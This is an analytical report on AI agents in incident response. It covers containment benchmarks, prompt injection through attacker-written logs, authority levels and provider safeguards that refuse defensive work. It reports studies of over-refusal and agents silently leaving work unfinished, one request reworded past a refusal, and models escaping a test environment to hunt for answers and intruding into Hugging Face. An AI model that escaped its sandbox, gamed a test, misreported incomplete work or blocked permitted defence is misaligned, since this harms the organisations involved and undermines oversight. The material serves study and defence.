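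Opus 4.7's lead also depends on how refusals are scored. It refused one of the ten cases on every attempt, and Wang and colleagues averaged its score over the other nine. If they had counted the refused case as zero, Opus 4.7 would have scored 71.1% for detection and 59.2% for planning, and several models would have beaten it on detection.

Invented findings are harder to quantify. *SecRespond* includes honesty as one of eight items under investigation quality, but its main results combine all eight. A checklist of real problems is also better at catching missed findings than invented ones.

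### Letting agents contain an attack

The agents in *SecRespond* worked on frozen copies and couldn't break anything. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models the power to act in a simulated company. The attack starts with a phishing email and continues with stolen credentials, movement to other machines and theft of data. An agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account. The agent has 15 steps, and the attacker keeps advancing unless the agent contains it.

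Each model played 40 episodes. Barnes reports how many included any containment and how many included at least one wrong containment. The fourth column of the table is the second number divided by the first.

| Model | Episodes with containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Share of the model's containment episodes with an error | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
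| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets, and roughly 30% of their actions were wrong. The models checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38–54% of containment actions.

Barnes describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and had the fewest episodes with an error. The fourth column makes that look less impressive, because Sonnet's lower total comes largely from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing. The attack continued in those episodes, and the scoring does not penalize this.

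These figures don't show how often an agent would cause an outage in a real company. The simulation covers one type of attack, and the agent's instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged it to use them. The paper has no human baseline, and it describes 20 evaluation scenarios at the tested difficulty but reports results on 40. Newer models may show more restraint. Still, all four models made the same kind of mistake, and a SOC that tested only whether its agent found the attacker would have missed it.

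### Text written by the attacker

Much of what a response agent reads comes from the attacker. An attacker can choose the page name in a web server's log or the username in a failed login, and can put any text in malware or a phishing email. A language model receives this text through the same channel as its instructions and, unlike a person reading the same log, may treat part of it as an instruction. This is known as prompt injection.

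Barnes planted three kinds of misleading text in the simulated evidence and counted an error when the agent made a tool call using something that appeared only in that text, such as a false machine name. The most effective kind caused errors in 15–25% of episodes, depending on the model, and the crudest in 0–7%. These rates may overstate the harm, since a harmless search for a planted machine name would count as an error, just as isolating a machine would. But when an agent has containment powers, attackers gain the option of tricking it into shutting down the defenders' own server.

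Attack material can also make an agent stop. In the case that Opus 4.7 refused, a malicious software package had spread and stolen credentials. The model produced no report, even though nobody had planted anything to make it stop. It seems plausible that an attacker could deliberately cause such a stop, but neither study measured this.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to treat logs and other artefacts as untrusted input when they feed them to AI systems. In practice, an agent that reads raw logs shouldn't also be able to act on them. It can instead pass a structured request to separate software, which checks that the target exists and looks for support in records the intruder couldn't have written, such as the cloud provider's own network logs. Text in the raw logs can still mislead the agent, but this separation limits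 what the agent can do as a result.

### Five levels of authority

An agent's authority should be decided separately for each action, since it may be safe to let an agent read every log but wrong to let it delete one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes this kind of control in Claude products, where users can always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. Five levels of authority cover most cases in a SOC.

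| Level | What the agent may do | Actions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Search and read | Searching logs, examining a copy of a disk |
| Propose | Draft an action that a person carries out | Notifying customers or regulators, deleting data |
| Act after approval | Carry out one action once a person agrees | Isolating a payment server, restoring from backup, replacing a key that many services share |
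| Act within fixed limits | Carry out listed actions without asking | Ending one user's sessions, isolating an employee's laptop for an hour |
| Act freely | Choose any action its access permits | Experiments on an isolated test copy |

Actions that are hard to undo, or that do a lot of damage when they are wrong, belong higher in the table, where the agent has less freedom. An action can have one of these properties without the other. Reconnecting an isolated payment server takes a minute, but it doesn't recover the sales lost in the meantime. Deleting a suspicious file may disturb nobody, but it can destroy the only evidence of how the intruder got in. A notice to customers can't be taken back, even though it changes no system.

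The limits at the fourth level have to cover how many actions the agent may take as well as which kinds. An agent that may isolate a laptop can isolate five hundred of them if it misreads a software update as malware, so the rule might allow three an hour and require a person after that. Separate software should enforce the limit, because attacker-written text can override a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. The account the agent runs under matters for the same reason. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* gives an incident-response agent as an example of a system that gets its own single-purpose account with only the access it needs.

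### A payment server at 3 a.m.

Suppose an agent finds signs at 3 a.m. that an intruder controls the payment server. It rates the evidence 90% likely to mean a real attack and wants to isolate the machine. The on-call engineer needs 30 minutes to wake up, read the evidence and decide. The figures below are invented for illustration:

- An outage costs $1,000 a minute at that hour, so 30 minutes cost $30,000.
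- If the alarm is false, reconnecting the server and sorting out failed payments costs another $10,000.
- If the attack is real, 30 more minutes of access let the intruder do $200,000 of damage, spread evenly over that time.
- Isolation stops all further damage, and the engineer always reaches the right decision.

The outage after 3:30 drops out of the comparison, because by then the engineer will have isolated a compromised server or reconnected a clean one whichever option the team chose. With p as the chance that the attack is real, the expected costs are:

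Isolate now = 30,000 + (1 − p) × 10,000

Wait = p × 200,000

At p = 0.9, isolating costs $31,000 and waiting costs $180,000. The two costs are equal at p = 40,000 / 210,000, or about 19%, so under these assumptions the agent could be badly overconfident and isolating would still be cheaper, though different assumptions would change the result.

| Change to the assumptions | Isolate now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
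| None | $31,000 | $180,000 |
| The true chance of an attack is 70% | $33,000 | $140,000 |
| The true chance of an attack is 10% | $39,000 | $20,000 |
| It is midday, an outage costs $10,000 a minute and the engineer answers in 5 minutes | $51,000 | $30,000 |
| The intruder has already taken most of the data and can do only $30,000 more damage | $31,000 | $27,000 |

A true chance of 70% matches the share of correct containment actions in Barnes's simulation. When attacks are rare, the true chance can be as low as 10% even for evidence rated at 90%. The triage system AIDA, for example, would be right far less often in a realistic queue than it was in its benchmark. A SOC can find out how often its agent's 90% ratings are right only by recording many of them and counting the correct ones.

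Instead of isolating the server or leaving it alone, the agent might block only its connections to unfamiliar outside addresses, so that payments continue. If that prevents 80% of the damage and causes no outage, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.2 × $200,000, or $36,000. This is slightly more than for full isolation, but a false alarm would cost almost nothing instead of $40,000. Given how often the agents in *OpenSec* acted against innocent targets, many teams would probably prefer the partial block.

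A team could also let the agent isolate the server if nobody answers within ten minutes. If nobody answers until 3:30, the expected cost is $81,000: $60,000 of damage during the ten minutes, $20,000 for the remaining outage and $1,000 for the chance of a false alarm. That is more than the cost of acting at once but much less than the cost of waiting the full half-hour, and the delay gives a person the chance to object.

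A company that could survive several needless outages but not one large theft should be readier to isolate than expected cost alone would justify. Expected cost also leaves out the risk that isolation will warn an intruder who has a foothold elsewhere. The agents are likely to have missed such a foothold, given their poor record of finding persistence mechanisms.

### What guidance from 2026 recommends

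In *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommends giving a triage agent read-only access to the SIEM and having it investigate every alert before a person sees it. During an incident, models should take notes, collect evidence, follow parallel lines of investigation and draft the final report. People should decide on containment, disclosure and what to tell customers.

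The reasoning is that people should never have to wait for work a model could have done. In the payment example, an engineer who finds the evidence already laid out might decide in five minutes rather than thirty, and the expected cost of waiting would fall from $180,000 to $30,000. Anthropic also advises deciding in advance who may authorise emergency steps, such as taking a service offline, and how quickly. It suggests introducing an agent on one noisy rule and comparing its verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks. Anthropic sells the models it recommends, but its advice on containment is more restrictive than some of the government guidance.

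The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, would let AI agents act autonomously only when the actions are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It wants human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a laptop changes the state of a system and is also reversible, so it falls under both rules. The sensible reading is that a person can approve a defined action in advance, under defined conditions. The agency also asks for human approval of destructive or irreversible recovery steps, including system restoration and rolling back data.

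Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain give stricter advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers agents in general. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, increase the agents' independence in stages, and have them stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. Isolating a payment server on 90% evidence is neither low-risk nor certain, so an agent following this advice would wake the engineer.

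The same agencies suggest that several agents should agree before any of them takes a moderate-stakes action, and that a person should also approve high-stakes ones. AIDA's results offer some support for this, since its checking roles removed most of the false escalations. But agents that use the same model and read the same logs are likely to make the same mistakes, and text planted in those logs would reach all of them.

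Human approval can also fail when requests are too frequent. *Trustworthy agents* raises the problem of repeated prompts in a task with dozens of actions, and the Australian agency lists oversight fatigue among the risks of using AI. An engineer who has already approved twenty harmless requests that night may not read the twenty-first. It makes more sense to let the agent end sessions and isolate laptops within fixed limits, and to wake someone only for actions that affect systems like the payment server.

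For the payment server, the team can do the calculation during working hours and turn the result into a rule. The owner of the payment service might agree that between midnight and 5 a.m. the agent may block unfamiliar outside connections for up to 30 minutes, but only if two independent records support the alert and the agent calls the engineer at the same time. Full isolation would still need the engineer's approval. This rule fits the Australian agency's test of a narrow, preapproved and reversible action, but it goes further than Anthropic's advice or the joint guidance allows.

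## Refusals of defensive requests: their sources and how often they occur

A company can authorise its response agent to examine a hacked payment server, but the model's provider can still stop the work because an attacker could make the same requests. Providers restrict these requests at several points, so a defender needs to know which kind of restriction they have met. Rewording a question may get past a model's refusal, but it won't restore a suspended account.

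### Four layers that can stop a request

| Layer | What happens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines because its developer trained it to turn down requests that look harmful | An ordinary reply such as "I can't help with that", sometimes with a reason or a safer suggestion |
| Separate classifier | A second AI system checks the exchange and blocks it | An error or policy notice, sometimes after part of the answer has appeared |
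| Rerouting | A classifier flags the request and a less capable model answers it | A notice of the switch, and an answer labelled with the other model's name |
| Action against the account | The provider cuts off a user after reviewing a pattern of use | Loss of access, even for harmless requests |

Trained refusal is part of the model itself, so it remains when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. The other three layers belong to the service around a hosted model.

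When a classifier blocks a request, the result usually looks like a software fault. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The reply was an API error with a message that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content and a link to a form for requesting an exemption.

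Text that the user did not write can trigger a block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected services. An agent in a SOC reads logs full of attack commands, so those logs could trigger a block even when the analyst only asks "when did this start?" PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that security researchers using Claude Code had simple follow-up messages rejected because of what came earlier in the session, and had to start again. During an investigation, restarting could lose the evidence the model had gathered, unless the team had saved it elsewhere.

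When the classifiers on Opus 5 or 5.5 flag a cybersecurity request, Anthropic's apps by default send it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, which may trigger the same check because the original request is still in the conversation. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards and may refuse the request.

When a program calls these models through the API, a blocked request is rerouted only if the developer has set that up. Otherwise, the program receives a response with status code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field with the reason the model stopped. A script that checks only the status code would record the blocked request as completed.

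The clearest example of action against an account comes from biology. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users whom Anthropic cut off because they had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. If a SOC's analysts all worked through one account, a mistaken decision of this kind would affect all of them at once.

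### Vague answers, inability and unfinished work

Suppose an analyst pastes in a scrambled command from the payment server and asks what it does. If the model declines, the analyst knows to try something else. A vague answer might explain that scrambled commands are often malicious and suggest calling a specialist, which looks like help but gives the analyst nothing to act on. The model may also be unable to unscramble the command, and may report this or give a wrong explanation. Looser safeguards would remove the refusal and might improve the vague answer, but they wouldn't give the model a skill it lacks. The analyst can test for inability by scrambling a harmless command the same way. If the model unscrambles that one correctly, inability probably doesn't explain its failure on the original.

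If a provider hid a restriction on security work, it would be hard for users to tell the restriction from a weak answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at first had hidden safeguards in a different area, against helping to develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reports that after criticism, Anthropic apologised, made the safeguards visible and warned that users might meet more false positives while it refined them.

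Agents can also leave work unfinished without making this clear. Suppose an agent has to analyse a malicious file, search other machines for its traces and write a report. A classifier blocks the analysis, so the agent searches only for the file's name, finds nothing and reports that no other machine is infected. Its account of the search may be accurate, but the search can't rule out infection if the malware changes its name on each machine. The software that runs the agent should log why each model call stopped and mark a blocked step as incomplete, much as AIDA's Executor does for failed searches.

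### What current models block by default

On its page about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, hiding malware from detection tools, sending stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
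| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, threat hunting, malware reverse engineering | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Under this list, nearly everything an analyst does during triage and investigation counts as benign. The exceptions are tasks in which defenders imitate attackers, such as writing an exploit to see whether a detection rule catches it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including those for evading detection tools. It blocks them anyway because the potential harm is high and attackers often use them.

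The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow. Because classifiers make mistakes, a provider that wants to miss fewer harmful requests has to block more harmless ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch and expected it to frustrate users.

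The rules for other Claude models are similar but not identical. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed two categories that the classifiers block by default, prohibited use and high-risk dual use. On Opus 5 and 5.5, requests to generate exploits, run penetration tests or look for weaknesses in compiled programs may go to Opus 4.8. Users can still scan source code for weaknesses and triage security issues.

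Anthropic's guidance on malware analysis is less consistent. It lists reverse engineering of malware as benign for Fable 5, but the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page says that classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis. A later version still says that anyone may triage alerts, but lists malware analysis, incident response and security operations among the work covered by the lowest tier of verified access. An analyst could therefore get help with an alert but be blocked when analysing the file that caused it.

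AppSec Santa (2026) describes one such block. The writer asked Claude Code about a worm that targeted Claude Code: which files it searched, how it encoded the stolen data and where it sent them. A team would need these details to find infected machines, but the writer received a policy notice from the classifiers that Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.7 in April.

Many other users have complained. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports a surge in false positives. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software says that most prompts to Opus 4.8 were blocked. These complaints show that blocks happen but not how often, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post.

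### 2,390 exchanges from a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed refusal rates. It analyses 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Earlier work, such as the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, had measured false refusals only on synthetic tasks.

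The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Campbell and colleagues treated every request as legitimate because it came from a defender in an authorised competition. They used word lists to identify attack terms, claims of authorisation and the type of task.

| Group of exchanges | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
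| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With an attack term | 30.5% |
| Without an attack term | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The eleven attack terms included "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Claims of authorisation included "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) and "authorized", but also weaker hints such as "our network" and "competition".

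Campbell and colleagues conclude that models judge requests by their resemblance to attacks and that stating one's authority backfires. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale AI, reports one partial exception but gives no figures for it. Models seemed somewhat more willing to help when students described damage that was already happening.

### Attack terms and claims of authorisation

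The 30.5% refusal rate must have applied to only about 5% of the requests, roughly 118, since the rates with and without attack terms average 12.2%. About 36 of these requests were refused. The other 255 refusals, about 88% of the total, were of requests containing none of the eleven words. Requests with attack terms were therefore much more likely to be refused, but the terms can't explain most of the refusals in the data.

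These figures also compare different requests. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they did not write each request both with and without attack terms. A student who typed "payload" may have wanted the model to write one, while a student who didn't may have wanted a firewall rule. Some of the gap probably reflects what the students asked for rather than how they phrased it.

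The evidence on authorisation is better because it includes an experiment. The researchers had a language model remove the claims of authorisation from refused requests while keeping the technical content, then sent the new versions. On the same set of tasks, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests the claim itself caused some of the refusals, perhaps because people trying to trick a model often pretend to have permission.

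However, the drop was about ten requests, and the paper reports no control in which the researchers sent the refused requests again unchanged. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so some refusals might have disappeared anyway.

Requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50.0%, compared with 28.7% for requests with an attack term alone. The published rates imply that the 50.0% is five refusals out of about ten requests, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

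Not every refusal was clearly a mistake. To train a competition team, a user asked Llama for a "sprayer", a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. Llama refused, but it supplied an outline after the researchers reworded the request as a "cybersecurity challenge". The purpose may have been legitimate, but the program is an attack tool, and nothing in either version of the request proves that the user had permission to run it.

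### How the study counted refusals

Campbell and colleagues used text patterns to find refusals, which they defined to include open refusals, polite deflections and vague answers. The 12.2% figure therefore covers more than outright refusals, although Campbell's summary describes it as a rate of outright refusal.

Some patterns would also match good answers. One matches "potentially" followed by "harmful", "dangerous" or "malicious", and a single match was enough to count the whole answer as a refusal. A full explanation of a suspicious file would count as a refusal if it called the file potentially malicious. This might help explain why system hardening, which means closing unneeded services and tightening settings, had the highest refusal rate of any task even though it involves little attack vocabulary. Good advice about hardening may well mention potentially dangerous settings.

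Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The patterns had marked 50% of them as refusals, while the researchers' majority judgement was 35%, and the two agreed on 80% of the answers. These figures imply that the patterns missed five real refusals and that 35 of the 100 answers they marked as refusals were not refusals.

Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow for the whole dataset. The share of answers marked as refusals was about four times as high in the checked sample as in the full data, so the sample can't have been representative. If the sample's error rates applied to all 2,390 exchanges, about 189 of the 291 marked answers would be real refusals and the patterns would have missed about 105 others, for a total of 294, almost the same as the published count. This estimate is rough because the number of missed refusals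 is based on only five cases.

Comparisons between groups are more at risk of error than the overall rate. If answers about malware contain phrases like "potentially malicious" more often than answers about firewalls do, the patterns would exaggerate the difference in refusal rates between the two. A team using the study to predict where it will be refused should therefore put less weight on the rates by task than on the overall rate.

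### What the embedding result means

To find out what predicts a refusal, Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers on different information about each request. One of them used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two requests to explain a malicious script would have similar embeddings even if they shared few words.

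The researchers scored each classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier that used only embeddings scored 0.827, while the one that used attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. The classifier that used the type of model that responded scored 0.623, and the one that used the task scored 0.569.

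Refused requests also clustered together. On average, 32.7% of a refused request's ten nearest neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% of an answered request's.

The low score for keywords doesn't mean that they have little effect when they occur. Of the refused requests, about 12.4% contained an attack term, compared with 3.9% of the answered ones. For a yes-or-no feature like this, the AUC is:

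0.5 + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2 = 0.54

Most requests contain no attack term, so the attack-term feature can't help predict which of those will be refused, even if a term strongly affects the few requests that contain one. Task also scores low because system hardening and malware analysis, which have high refusal rates, make up little of the data.

The figure of 0.827 shows that refusals depend in a fairly regular way on the text of the request. It doesn't show that a model refuses because a request resembles harmful material, since an embedding also reflects the subject, the style and whether the user wants an explanation or a working program. Also, if the text patterns mark good answers about malware as refusals, a classifier that recognises malware requests will appear to predict refusals well. Campbell and colleagues say that what the models respond to is an open question.

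The study also can't show whether refusals hurt the defence. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. They argue that refusals would hinder agents more than people, because an agent can't rephrase a refused request, and that an agent might report a task complete after failing part of it, but they didn't test any agents. Some agents do retry, and a developer can program one to rephrase a refused request or pass it to a person.

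### The same models with their refusals removed

All three models in the competition study date from 2024. Two studies from 2026 included newer models and instead compared open-weight models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. Because both versions come from the same original model, this isolates the effect of refusal training better than comparing Claude with GPT would.

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on finding and repairing weaknesses in code. Open refusal was not the main problem when the models had to detect a weakness, classify it or locate the faulty line. The original Gemma and its altered version each gave a usable answer about 97% of the time. The original Qwen gave usable answers slightly more often than its altered version.

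The quality of the answers differed a little between the original and altered models. The original Gemma was slightly better than the altered one at deciding whether code contained a weakness (58.4% correct against 57.2%), but the altered Qwen was better than the original Qwen (56.8% against 55.7%). Both altered models were better at picking out a faulty line on the first guess, though none of the four did it well. Gemma's rate rose from 9.0% to 10.1% and Qwen's from 4.1% to 7.0%.

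The gap was much larger for repair. Li and colleagues asked both versions of Gemma to fix 59 weaknesses in Java programs and worded each request in three ways. One wording used neutral language about code review, another added that the user had permission to carry out a security review, and the third used professional security terms.

| Result on 177 repair requests | Original Gemma | Altered Gemma |
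|---|---|---|
| Contained a usable patch | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Patch could be applied to the program | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Repaired program compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Patch blocked the known attack | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Patch also passed all other tests | 2 requests | 6 requests |

The original model's result depended heavily on wording. It produced 32 usable patches for the 59 neutral requests, 13 when the request mentioned permission and 8 when it used security terms. The altered model produced 40 with neutral wording and a total of 80 across the other two sets, so its rate hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the competition data that security language can reduce the help a defender gets, because the code to repair was the same each time and only the wording differed. But the permission wording also described an internal security review, so its effect may not come from the claim of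 permission alone.

A missing patch may be a refusal, a repair described only in general terms, or output the test software couldn't read, and the counts don't separate these cases. More patches also didn't lead to many more working repairs. With neutral wording, the original model completed two full repairs and the altered one completed one. The original also did slightly better on neutral requests in other languages, with six successes against five in 71 Python cases and seven against four in 65 C and C++ cases. Defenders using these models would have recovered much of the lost help by using plain code-review language, without any change to the safeguards.

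The other study, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026), tested agents on 30 small tasks in an isolated environment. The tasks included finding a planted weakness, showing that an attacker could reach it and checking a repair. Each version of a model made 150 attempts.

| Model | Original version succeeded | Altered version succeeded |
|---|---|---|
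| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |

David and Gervais recorded no refusals in Gemma 4 31B's runs, so the gap between it and its altered version isn't strong evidence that safety training badly impairs security agents. The altered Gemma models also did better on ordinary coding tasks, where there was nothing to refuse. The alteration may have changed how well the models follow instructions or use tools. In a fourth pair, the altered Llama 3.1 8B couldn't follow the tool format at all.

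These results neither confirm nor rule out the fear that refusals will disable defensive agents. They do show that a model that rarely refuses can still fail at the work, since the original Gemma 4 31B never refused but succeeded only once in 150 attempts. Both studies also left out the classifiers and rerouting around hosted models, and these caused many complaints from 2026.

### Rates for hosted models in 2026

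Anthropic has released some figures for its classifiers, but not their false-positive rate for defenders, which is the share of legitimate defensive requests they block.

According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions were rerouted. This figure combines rerouting for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and is a share of all sessions, including those that involved none of these subjects. If security work made up 2% of sessions and the classifiers rerouted every one, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

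Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, than from the earlier ones on Fable 5, according to Kelly on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. This is probably a real improvement for defenders, but the figure is relative and includes correct blocks. It would fit a fall from ten interventions per session to four, or from one in every ten sessions to one in every 25.

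Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that false positives are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories. The company charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, but only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest. As of September 2026, these were biology, the development of advanced language models and attempts to copy Claude's internal reasoning, but not cybersecurity.

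An average refusal rate can hide a high rate in one field. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on graduate-level science questions when independent testers left out refusals, and 55.6% when they counted them as failures. These scores imply that it refused about 40% of those questions, although its score across all subjects fell only to 74.9%. Security analysts could likewise be blocked far more often than the average user.

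The article also compares results with and without rerouting on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks rerouted to it. The combined score of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were rerouted. The flagged tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the difference, but a defender who gets the weaker model should expect somewhat worse work.

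For defensive work itself, the most direct result on a hosted model from 2026 comes from *SecRespond*, in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused one of ten intrusion cases on every attempt. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result does show that trying again may not help when the evidence itself causes the refusal.

Evidence on OpenAI's and Google's current models is more indirect. SIABench used a jailbreak to get past GPT-5's refusals, so it did not measure a refusal rate. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested newer models on office tasks such as approving payments and sharing customer records. Each task had one version that company rules allowed and one that they did not. Permitted tasks that the provider blocked were counted as incomplete, so the share of permitted tasks left incomplete is an upper limit on how often such blocks occurred.

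| Model | Permitted tasks left incomplete |
|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 15.8% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.3% |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.3% |

The actual share of blocks may be far lower, because a model could also fail a task or stop out of its own caution. The tasks contain much less attack material than the evidence a SOC handles, so the ceiling doesn't apply to incident response.

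A SOC can measure how often a model refuses its requests by replaying requests from past investigations and recording every block, switch of model and vague answer. It would need a large sample, because a hundred requests without a block would still be consistent with a true block rate of 3%. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 requests during an investigation would be blocked at least once about 78% of the time, assuming that blocks occur independently. But blocks would probably cluster in cases that involve exploits or live malware, so those cases are worth testing separately.

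## Two incidents in which models refused the defenders

In the competition study, a refusal could at worst lose a student team some points. In 2026, models refused requests from two companies that were responding to real intrusions. In July, hosted models blocked Hugging Face from analysing the logs of an attack. In October, OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding tool, ran into similar refusals over malicious code. Both companies eventually found a model that would do the work. Most public information about the refusals comes from the companies themselves, so it matters which parts of their accounts other evidence supports.

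### The attack on Hugging Face

The attackers got in by uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers process datasets automatically. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset used two weaknesses in that process to run the attackers' code. The attackers then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for cloud services and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers that share work). They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

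When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July (Willison, 2026). It had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual refusals turned down. The models had broken out of the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face. By Willison's account, OpenAI discovered its role only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

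Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a combination of its models drove the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to Dubach's summary of it in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action took place early on Thursday 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's own systems on Saturday, and the company cut off their access on Monday. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent roughly two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. Early reports of one agent working over one weekend understated both the number of models and the length of the campaign.

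noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day.

| Day in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Moving through server clusters and networks |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and stored source code |
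| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Taking data out, securing continued access and cleaning up |

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The agents may have taken others that the team could not recover. The daily figures contradict Help Net Security's description, based on an early post-mortem, of activity that peaked on the final day.

### How a triage model caught the intrusion

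Hugging Face uses a language model to triage signals from its systems, and says a correlation between several of these signals revealed the attack. This is one of the few public cases in which model-based triage caught a serious intrusion at a real company. One case doesn't establish how often the model misses attacks, and Hugging Face didn't report in its disclosure how many harmless alerts the model escalates.

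The warning may also have come late, or nobody may have acted on it at once. In its Thursday disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, or Sunday at the earliest, but the agents had been inside since Saturday. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It would have had little reason to do this if the alert had reached someone promptly on Saturday, so the delay may have had more to do with weekend staffing than with the model.

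### The log analysis that hosted models blocked

The team then had to work out what the agents had done. Its log held more than 17,000 events, and some entries would have meant little to a person reading them. Willison quotes one command that unpacked a compressed and encoded block of text and ran the result as a program. In a log, such a block looks like a long string of random letters and digits, and an analyst has to decode it to find out what the program did. Another command overrode the normal lookup of internet addresses so that connections went to one fixed address.

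Hugging Face first sent this material to frontier models through their providers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channel the attackers used to control machines. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked tasks as malware and incident-response analysis.

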